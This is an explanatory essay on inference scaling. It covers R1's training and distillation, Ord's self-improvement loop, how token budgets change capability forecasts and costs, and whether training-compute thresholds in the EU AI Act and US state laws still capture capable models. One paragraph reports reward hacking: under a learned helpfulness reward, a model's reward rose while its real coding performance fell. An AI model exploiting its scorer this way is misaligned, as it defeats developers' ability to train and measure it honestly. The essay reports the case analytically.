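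Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so after normalization each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, learned from about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer during training, and it used words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often. When the team doubled the maximum answer length late in training, both accuracy and length jumped.

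AlphaZero's network learns to choose good moves without search, whereas R1-Zero learned to reason both better and for longer. Each of its answers therefore took more inference compute than before.

Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can lower that cost. DeepSeek used a partly trained version of R1 to write several answers to each of many questions and kept only the correct ones. These answers and some other material made up about 800,000 examples, averaging 5,400 tokens each. DeepSeek then trained six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on them. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), these distilled models did better than small models trained directly by reinforcement learning, and the two largest beat OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematics and coding. The small models still write long chains of thought,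 so the saving comes from cheaper tokens.

Small models may do better as students because they are slow to discover good reasoning on their own. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned more from the same amount of reinforcement learning compute.

### How far the loop goes

In other language models, as in o1, each equal gain from reinforcement learning takes more compute than the last. Cheng and colleagues find that forecasts based on this pattern hold for mathematics up to about twice the compute used to fit them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that a model's quality before reinforcement learning strongly predicts its performance afterward, with absolute correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute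 for LLMs* finds that the best score more reinforcement learning could reach also depends on the training method.

Developers have also been making models smaller and training them on more text. In Ruiloba Portilla's analysis for MIRI, the ratio of a model's parameter count to the count that DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommends for its training compute has fallen by 42% a year, halving about every 15 months. The same analysis puts the fall in the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests at about 73-fold a year, but this estimate uses the prices companies charge, and other ways of averaging the data give very different rates.

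Small, heavily trained models make sense for any company with many users, because they reduce the cost of every answer. They also make it cheaper to generate training examples in-house. The trend therefore fits with a company running the search-and-learn loop, but doesn't show that any company is doing so.

### Ord's scenario

In the Forethought essay, Ord describes two ways for a laboratory to use inference to improve training. One is to have a model generate many proofs and programs, keep the best, and add them to the next model's pretraining text. This could let developers keep scaling up pretraining if they are running out of good human text.

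His more dramatic scenario copies AlphaGo Zero. The laboratory strengthens an ordinary model, M₀, with a very long chain of thought, then trains a new model, M₁, to give the same final answers without the hidden reasoning. M₁ with long reasoning should be better than M₀ with long reasoning, so the laboratory can use it to train M₂, and so on. If each round took less time than a new pretraining run, capabilities could rise quickly. Outsiders might not notice, because the laboratory wouldn't need to release the intermediate models.

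Ord is unsure that training the search's results back into the system would work. He warns that the process might level off quickly, need much larger models, or take too long to be practical. R1 didn't test whether a model can learn to answer without writing out the reasoning, since DeepSeek's distilled models were trained to write it out.

One problem is that a learned scorer makes mistakes, whereas the rules of Go always identify the winner correctly. These mistakes do the most damage on hard questions. Suppose a scorer accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 91% of the accepted answers are right, but that falls to 34% if the model is right only 5% of the time. A new model trained on the accepted answers would then learn mostly from errors on the questions where it had the most room to improve.

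Training can also teach a model to exploit its scorer's mistakes. When Guo and colleagues used a learned model of helpfulness as the reward, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. They therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training. They say that tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, remain an open problem for this method. A company can have a model edit and score its own essays, as Ord suggests, but the highest-scoring essays won't necessarily be better.

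Checks can also be accurate but slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took a long time, and R1 solved 49.2% of the problems on one software engineering benchmark, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek's earlier model, V3. On the AIME exam, where checking is almost instant, R1 scored 79.8% and V3 scored 39.2%. The team expected to speed up the training by running the tests alongside it.

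Model size is another limit. AlphaGo Zero's network had only one game to learn, yet it played far worse without search than with it. A language model would have to learn the results of long reasoning on every subject. Ruiloba Portilla cites research by Huang and colleagues which found that models below a critical size can't learn rare, complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks take up their capacity. Search takes less compute with a smaller model, but the model also has less capacity to learn the results.

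Some problems, such as finding the way out of a new maze, also need many steps however good the model is.

Ord later concluded that most future gains from reinforcement learning will require models to reason for longer when people use them. This also weakens the scenario, because if laboratories could easily train reasoning back into their models, the models would need to do less of it in use.

These doubts concern how far and how fast the loop can run. They are weakest in mathematics and programming, where computers can check most answers. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the conditions for Ord's loop are in place, but that no one can tell from public data whether any company is running it.

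### Which compute counts as training

The same search computation counts as training or inference compute depending on its purpose. The 800 simulations behind each of AlphaZero's training moves helped build the program, so they count as training compute, as do the answers R1-Zero got wrong during training. The simulations AlphaZero runs in a match are inference compute.

Ord approximates the compute used over a model's lifetime as

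C ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of answers users request and I the number of tokens per answer. With his round figures for a model like GPT-4, D is 10^13 and I is 1,000, so answering users takes more compute than pretraining after ten billion answers. Inference inside the laboratory belongs to the middle term, which doesn't grow with the number of users. A company with many users can therefore afford a great deal of it if the result is a model that answers with fewer tokens.

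R1's training after pretraining still used little compute compared with pretraining itself. Reinforcement learning and creating the example answers took 147,000 GPU-hours and cost about $294,000. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* puts R1-Zero's part of this at 3.75% of the pretraining compute, which makes the total about 5.5%.

Distillation makes it unclear how much training compute to count for a model. Using the common approximation of six operations per parameter per token, three passes over DeepSeek's 800,000 examples took the 32-billion-parameter student about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Pretraining V3, the model behind its teacher, took about 3.3 × 10^24, over 1,000 times as much. Counting only the compute used on the student, including its own pretraining, leaves out the work that produced its examples. Adding all of the teacher's compute attributes to the student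 the training of a model that DeepSeek would have built anyway, and counts that training again for each of the six students.

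## What does this mean for forecasts of AI capability?

Forecasts of AI capability usually extend a line through the scores of successive models, and many testers give every model the same modest limit on inference compute. The choice of limit can change the forecast. Suppose that with a limit of a million tokens per task, an old model scores 30% and a new one 40%, and that with ten million, they score 35% and 65%. The improvement is 10 points at the lower limit and 30 at the higher one.

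### Scores that depend on the budget

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap in hacking. Its *More compute, more capability* gives time horizons for a set of short hacking exercises. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a given success rate, here 80%. The best models' time horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

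The trend also depends on the token budget. AISI had estimated that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so if the horizon at the smaller budget doubles every 4.7 months, the horizon at the larger one doubles every 2.9. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 6-fold at the smaller budget and 17-fold at the larger. A forecaster who started from 2 hours at the smaller budget would expect 12 hours a year later, while one who started from 14 hours at the larger budget would expect about 240, or six working weeks. The second forecast is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month and 60% figures come from slightly different sets of models.

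Longer tasks take more tokens, which explains much of the difference. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. One-minute tasks took thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks took millions, and week-long tasks would take billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the hacking tasks. No model with a budget under 30 million tokens finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

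In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five public tests, with token budgets well above the usual ones. The budgets count every token a model reads or writes. The last column of the table shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets.

| Test | Highest usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tried | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
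|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

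The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because the team raised the budget by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, by contrast, a 600-fold increase in tokens led to almost no improvement. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak.

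The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, since the team used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The scoring also helped the models, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of a model's submissions was right, even when the model hadn't been told which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most tests. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

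Newer models made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving as the budget grew. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mainly solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, but saved tokens less consistently. A test with a small budget can therefore miss much of the progress between generations. Progress is also uneven, as AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

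### Measuring in hours and dollars

METR, which tests AI agents, tries to avoid the problem by giving models enough tokens for their success rate to level off. Its review of ways to measure capability says that a score at a fixed budget is good enough when scores level off early, but less useful when they keep rising. But a large budget can make a test too easy. The review quotes AISI's explanation that it capped tokens at 2.5 million because models otherwise succeeded too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon.

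*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's estimates for November 2026. The length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured mostly on software tasks, is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

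These estimates are hard to predict even a few months ahead. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast, made that January, of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised this because growth might have sped up. A few weeks later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the forecast, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was also wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours.

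The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis varied the human times, not the token budget, so it doesn't conflict with AISI's finding that the growth rate depends on the budget.

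A horizon measured on tests can also be longer than the one models achieve in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the two using data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons estimated from test scores were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. A larger inference budget might close some of that gap, but in much everyday work the model has no automatic way to check whether it has succeeded.

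Time horizons leave out cost, so METR (2026) proposed a second measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an agent make the same progress. Agents usually do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. METR tried this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. An agent with an expenditure horizon of $3,000 would therefore be as good as a person at finding a 1.2% speed-up, and worse at finding much larger ones.

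METR ran six long attempts and estimated horizons of between zero and $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements. The Decoder, a technology news site, compares these amounts with the roughly $250,000 of human work that has gone into the contest, and notes that METR didn't test the newest models. The measure will stop working if agents become better than people at every budget, because their curves will no longer cross.

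### What will a million-dollar task cost in two years?

If inference keeps getting cheaper, a very expensive run today shows what an ordinary user will be able to afford later. Noam Brown illustrates this with a task that costs $1 million now and $100 a year from now, a 10,000-fold fall. Two published estimates of the yearly fall are far lower. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Ruiloba Portilla's analysis for MIRI finds a 73-fold yearly fall in the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad set of tests. The table applies each rate to a task that costs $1 million today.

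| Source of the rate | Fall in cost per year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 5 times | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 10 times | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| MIRI, without the outlier | 27 times | $37,000 | $1,400 |
| MIRI, median | 73 times | $13,700 | $190 |
| Brown's illustration | 10,000 times | $100 | 1 cent |

The estimates differ partly because they have different starting points. For each score on the index, the MIRI analysis tracks the cost of the cheapest model that reaches it. If the first model to reach a score was unusually expensive, the cost then seems to collapse. This happened with o1, which used many tokens at a high price. The weighted average fall in cost is 32,000-fold a year with o1's score level included and 27-fold without it.

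How fast costs fall also depends on the kind of task. Developers can train small models to do well on familiar tests, and Epoch AI warns that such models tend to do better on tests than in general use. Epoch's own example uses a harder test, FrontierMath. Reaching about 27% on it took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. Each token from the newer model cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

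Brown's figure is only an illustration, and training alone is unlikely to cut costs that fast. In the MIRI analysis, ten times the training compute cut the tokens needed for a given score on science questions by a factor of 14.4. At that rate, a 10,000-fold cut would take nearly 3,000 times the training compute, whereas training compute has grown by a factor of about 100 between successive GPT models.

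The cost of a single task can fall much faster than the average. Suppose a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and a program can check each answer at almost no cost. If the next model costs the same to run and nearly always succeeds on the first attempt, the cost of a correct answer falls about 10,000-fold. Brown's illustration is plausible for a task like that, but a better model saves less on a project that takes weeks of dependent steps. For hard, long work, Epoch AI's range is the safest of the three to plan with.

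At Epoch AI's rate, a 50-million-token run will in 16 to 22 months cost what a 2.5-million-token run costs today. AISI's 14-hour horizon is therefore a rough preview of what a user with today's small budget could buy by then. That horizon is probably too low, because users will also have better models. But an expensive run gives no preview of tasks that current models can't solve at any budget, and those may be the tasks forecasters most need to know about.

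Costs could also start to fall more slowly. Epoch AI expects that models below a certain size will be too small for general agent work, however well their developers train them. And a user who always wants the best available result may not save anything. METR's review cites research by Gundlach and colleagues finding that a fixed capability gets much cheaper over time, while the best performance keeps getting more expensive.

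### Chips and waiting time

A forecaster can learn from a million-dollar run what one customer can buy, but not how many customers could be served at once. Raising the budget for every task from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million takes about 20 times as much computing, so a company with a fixed number of chips could handle only a twentieth as many tasks. If its capacity tripled every year, it would need about 2.7 years to handle the original number. Smaller models and shorter answers would shorten that delay because they free up chips, but a price cut that only reduced the company's profits would not.

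Long runs also take time, though less than the token counts suggest. Many of an agent's tokens come from rereading its earlier work, which a computer can process in bulk, while it has to write new tokens one after another. Suppose an agent reads 99 tokens for every one it writes, and writes 100 a second. A run of 50 million tokens then includes 500,000 written ones and takes about an hour and 25 minutes, while a run of a billion takes about 28 hours. AISI cites a model that used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

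Running several attempts in parallel can shorten the wait, but how much depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget this way helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model only has to answer a question. It helped least on tasks in a computer environment that changes as the model works, because each step depends on earlier ones.

Some delays and costs have nothing to do with tokens. In METR's NanoGPT runs, agents' experiments to test their ideas made up 70% to 90% of most bills, so cheaper tokens would have left most of that cost in place. METR thinks a better setup would have cut it, but a forecast for research work still has to include the price and duration of experiments.

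### Training sped up too

Inference is only part of recent progress. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reported how well the company's models predict text after pretraining alone. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of two means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Forecasters usually track the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and a lower figure is better.

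OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the models' loss on this sample fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in seven months as it did in the previous four years.

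*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was little better at predicting text than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years therefore came from post-training and from reasoning models, which use more inference. The underlying models began improving quickly again with GPT-5.3. A forecaster who had decided in 2025 that better pretraining no longer mattered would not have predicted this.

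The size of the acceleration is uncertain. The sample of code is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the jump but thinks it happened because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of research at once. If that is right, the faster rate is partly catching up and shouldn't last.

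Anthropic published its own curve in December. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but says it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Techkoll adds that, in Anthropic's experience, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved test scores but barely changed the loss.

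Loss and test scores also diverge in 2026. The loss improves faster that year, but two indexes that combine many tests, one from METR and one from Epoch AI, show no acceleration. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that this may be because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Scores can then rise while the underlying model hardly changes, as they did before 2026, and the underlying model can improve suddenly without a jump in scores. METR presents this as a hypothesis in an unfinished note. If it is correct, the indexes have risen steadily because progress has alternated between the underlying model and its use of extra tokens, and a forecaster who extends the trend is assuming that one will always speed up when the other slows.

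Training remains just as important when models use more inference. In AISI's tests, the newer models gained more from 50 million tokens than the older ones did because their developers had trained them better. A forecast that raises only the inference budget of today's models will leave out the gains from better training.

### Could anyone have forecast poker's leap?

The trend in poker programs before 2017 did not indicate how much search would improve them. Brown's pace of scaling was a factor of 100 in three years. At that pace, larger tables would have taken about eight years to match the immediate gain from search in turn hold'em, if the trend had continued that long. The competition results couldn't have shown this difference because the time limits allowed little search.

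A forecaster who looked beyond the trend had some evidence that search would help in poker. Chess and Go programs relied on search, and Ganzfried and Sandholm had already improved a poker program by searching on the last betting round. That evidence didn't show how large the gain would be, and its size surprised even Brown.

Something similar happened with language models in 2024. Epoch AI finds that several measures of capability clearly accelerated around the time reasoning models came out, though mostly in programming and mathematics. In 2023, Brown had predicted large gains from inference, but he gave no date or size. One good forecast by someone with a strong reason to expect the result doesn't show that others can make such forecasts reliably.

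The leap also came at different times for different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread that has continued since then, separates Epoch AI's index by developer. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each rate was steady before and after. The post suggests that Anthropic's acceleration was the same shift to reasoning models, a year later. A forecaster who saw two accelerations in the industry's best scores might expect a third, even though each company may have had only one.

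The best way to anticipate a leap like the one in poker is to test a kind of compute that nobody has used much and see how quickly performance rises. In poker, that meant running the same program with and without search, which takes far less computing than building a table a hundred times larger. AISI now tests language models this way, with budgets that can exceed 100 million tokens. In one comparison on its short hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

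## Do rules based on training compute still work?

Lawmakers who set a compute threshold expect the models most likely to cause a catastrophe to be the ones that took the most compute to train, and they place duties on the companies that train those models. Inference scaling makes this forecast less reliable, because users can make a model more capable after its developer has finished counting training compute.

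### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A company can work out a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody can test the model's abilities yet. For example, 20,000 chips that each do 10^15 useful operations a second will reach 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives four more reasons: governments can measure compute, detect it and deny people access to it, and only a few companies make the chips. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) adds that models used to gain abilities fairly predictably as developers used more compute. Regulators could therefore use compute to estimate capability, and leave alone the large part of the industry that trains smaller models.

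The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does fairly well by these standards, but inference compute does badly because a developer can't know beforehand how many tokens its customers will use.

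### What the laws count

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which gives its developer extra duties. Under Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, this total includes computing meant to improve the model before release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Inference used to produce training material therefore counts toward the total, as Ord also notes. The AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities.

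California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". Any developer above the threshold must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a safety framework and follow it.

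The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same threshold, counting rule and revenue test. Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
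| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | Starts January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Computing named in the total | Pretraining, fine-tuning, synthetic data | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Same as California | Same as California |
| Other test | Designation for capability | Revenue above $500 million brings more duties | Same as California | Same as California |

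The state laws mention neither synthetic data nor inference. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and uses another 2 × 10^25 to have an older model write and check the training examples. If the operations spent on the examples count, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. Otherwise, the company is just under the threshold. The laws list what the total "shall include", which doesn't rule out counting other things, so a regulator could argue for the higher figure.

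Rules based on training compute can also easily miss distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's answers. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, New York's original act had a separate test that covered some models with abilities similar to a frontier model's if the computing cost more than $5 million. The act also defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. The 2026 amendment dropped both tests. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says the change narrows who counts as a large developer.

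The federal government has no fixed threshold. President Trump revoked the 2023 order that had set one at 10^26 FLOP. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the 2026 order on voluntary testing leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency to set the threshold.

None of these thresholds counts the compute that customers use after release.

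### Ord's objection

Toby Ord argues that a model below a threshold can perform like one above it if someone gives it enough inference compute. The Forethought essay offers a rule of thumb for the size of the effect:

effective training compute, in powers of ten = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute comes out at 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, close to a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. The 10^24 model is below every threshold in the table, while the 10^27 model is above all of them.

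Ord expects people to use such large multiples of the usual compute on a few important tasks first. A company can't afford 100,000 times the usual compute for every customer, but a company or a criminal can afford it for one problem. This makes the objection more serious for misuse than for ordinary business, because someone who wants help with one weapon doesn't need to serve millions of users.

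In the February 2025 essay, Ord warned that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach". By October, Ord thought it complicated thresholds but wasn't necessarily a reason to abandon them. Models with a lot of training also benefit from inference, so the most capable models will probably still be above the threshold.

In *The Inference Gap*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Caparelli Piochi calls the problem "threshold decoupling" and gives DeepSeek's R1 as an example. R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

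This shows that a model below the thresholds can be among the best of its time. It doesn't show that inference made up for missing training, because o1 also reasons at length and OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it took to train. DeepSeek may have trained more efficiently. It is more informative to compare R1 with V3, the model that DeepSeek built it from. R1 scored about twice as high as V3 on the AIME exam after about 5% more training compute. Much of that gain depends on long chains of thought, which use inference compute that no threshold counts.

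### What 2,700 times the tokens would mean

On a set of science questions, models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score. A model trained with 10^24 operations is three tenfold steps below one trained with 10^27, so at that rate it would need 14 × 14 × 14, or about 2,700, times as many tokens to match it.

The smaller model would also use less compute for each token. If compute per token grows 3.2 times with each tenfold increase in training compute, as estimated earlier, the larger model would use about 32 times as much per token. The 10^24 model would then need only 2,700 / 32, or about 85, times the inference compute of the larger one.

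The calculation is fragile because the factor of 14 comes from a single step, between 10^24 and 10^25, on one test. Ord's estimates of the exchange rate, applied to the same three steps, give between 1,000 and a million times the inference. The smaller model could also stop improving long before it caught up, and then no number of tokens would be enough.

If the rate did hold, a question that the larger model answers with 10,000 tokens would take the smaller one 27 million. At 100 tokens a second, a single chain of that length would take about three days. If the smaller model has 50 billion parameters, each token takes about 10^11 FLOP, so the answer takes 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP, less than 1/300,000 of the model's training compute. A million such answers would take nearly three times the compute used to train the model.

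Inference for the million answers would be expensive and easy to notice, which is one reply to Ord. But inference for the single answer, which he fears most, would be hard to distinguish from a cloud company's ordinary business. Ord also points out that a company can spread inference over many sites, whereas training works best in one place, so governments that watch the largest data centers would see less of the inference.

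In poker, a threshold on training compute would have failed. If a regulator had set one at a million core hours in 2018, it would have covered Baby Tartanian8 and Libratus but missed Modicum, which narrowly beat Baby Tartanian8 and used less than 0.1% of Libratus's computing resources. It would also have missed Pluribus a year later.

### What a threshold can still do

Training-compute thresholds have so far worked better for language models than they would have for poker programs. In Ruiloba Portilla's analysis for MIRI, gains from extra tokens levelled off, and models with more training stayed ahead at every token budget. In most periods, the run with the most tokens did not get the best score. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference can add only so much to a given amount of training, and that this slightly weakens Ord's worry that a 10^24 FLOP model could perform like a 10^27 FLOP one.

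That limit could rise, since newer models generally keep improving up to larger token budgets. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts with a checker, so it describes ordinary use fairly well but is less reliable for someone who tries thousands of times to write a working exploit and tests each attempt.

A training-compute threshold still works for identifying the most capable models, because their developers use large amounts of compute for both training and inference. It has become much less reliable as a sign that every model below it is harmless.

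Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, make a similar distinction. They accept that the strongest results usually come from models at or near the frontier. But as cheaper models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the best models stay far ahead. They cite a technique that helped Qwen3-4B, a very small open model, perform as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Such test results don't show that a small model is dangerous, but they do show that the gap can be narrower than the difference in training suggests. (Most of the team work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company has to follow these laws.)

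California's legislators didn't assume that models below the threshold are safe. They wrote in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need more legislation. The law mainly requires developers to publish documents and report incidents, so when the threshold misses a model, the main loss is those documents and reports.

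A ban would depend much more on the threshold. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has proposed an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23, and require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22. If inference could raise a permitted model to the level of a prohibited one, the agreement would fail at its main purpose. Ruiloba Portilla did the analysis on a fellowship with this team and recommends accounting for this effect when setting the thresholds.

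Several researchers defend thresholds only as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine. Ansari (2026) reviews this debate in *Beyond Training* and reaches the same view. The review describes a paper by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to stay under a threshold. Besides using more inference, a developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, or expand an existing model. Regulators therefore need another way to find the models that thresholds miss.

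### Lower the threshold

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. If using 14 times the tokens makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute, a regulator would have to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 to account for people using 200 times the usual tokens, and to 10^23 to account for 2,700 times.

A lower threshold would cover many more companies. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models are above 10^26 now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Regulators who want to keep the law focused on the frontier would therefore want to raise the threshold over time, while those worried about inference would want to lower it.

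Ord suggests a rule that would cover models with more than 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, as well as models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, that were trained to benefit from a lot of inference. He concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. The rule may also come too late to separate models trained this way from others, since leading developers now routinely train their models to reason at length.

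Adding customers' inference to the total would be harder still. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* argues that any measure of a model's performance should include that inference. Ord objects that thresholds regulate dangerous objects, while a combined total would depend on how people use them. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another.

California can change the figure only by passing a new law. Late changes to the bill removed the Attorney General's power to adjust its scope by regulation, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

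### Regulate the company

Rules can also place duties on an organization based on its activities as a whole. They could require a company to review any release that allows much longer reasoning, whichever model it uses. Goemans and colleagues see such rules as a foundation for other rules. They warn that organization-level rules do little about open models or scattered developers, and can turn into box-ticking or protect established companies from competition.

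Rules that apply to companies have an advantage when a developer uses inference to train stronger models in private. Ord argues that the EU threshold brings oversight only when a company puts a model on the European market, so its best internal systems could improve without outsiders knowing. Ansari cites Pistillo's different reading, that the Act also covers systems companies use internally, with narrow exceptions. The American laws address internal use more clearly. They require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use, normally every three months.

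The $500 million revenue test is a step toward regulating companies, but it applies only to developers that have already passed the compute threshold. A company with $10 billion in revenue has no duties under these laws if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. A company that trains nothing and runs someone else's open model with thousands of times the usual number of tokens has no duties either.

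### Test what the model can do

Regulators could also decide which models to cover by testing them. Ord suggests tests that assume a large inference budget. He notes that the EU could do this under the existing Act, because the AI Office can already designate models based on their capabilities, but that California's law doesn't allow it.

Tests measure the danger more directly than compute does, but they can't replace the threshold completely. Somebody has to decide which of the thousands of new models to test, and training compute is an easy way to choose. Tests also come after training, when the developer has already spent the money and someone could steal the model.

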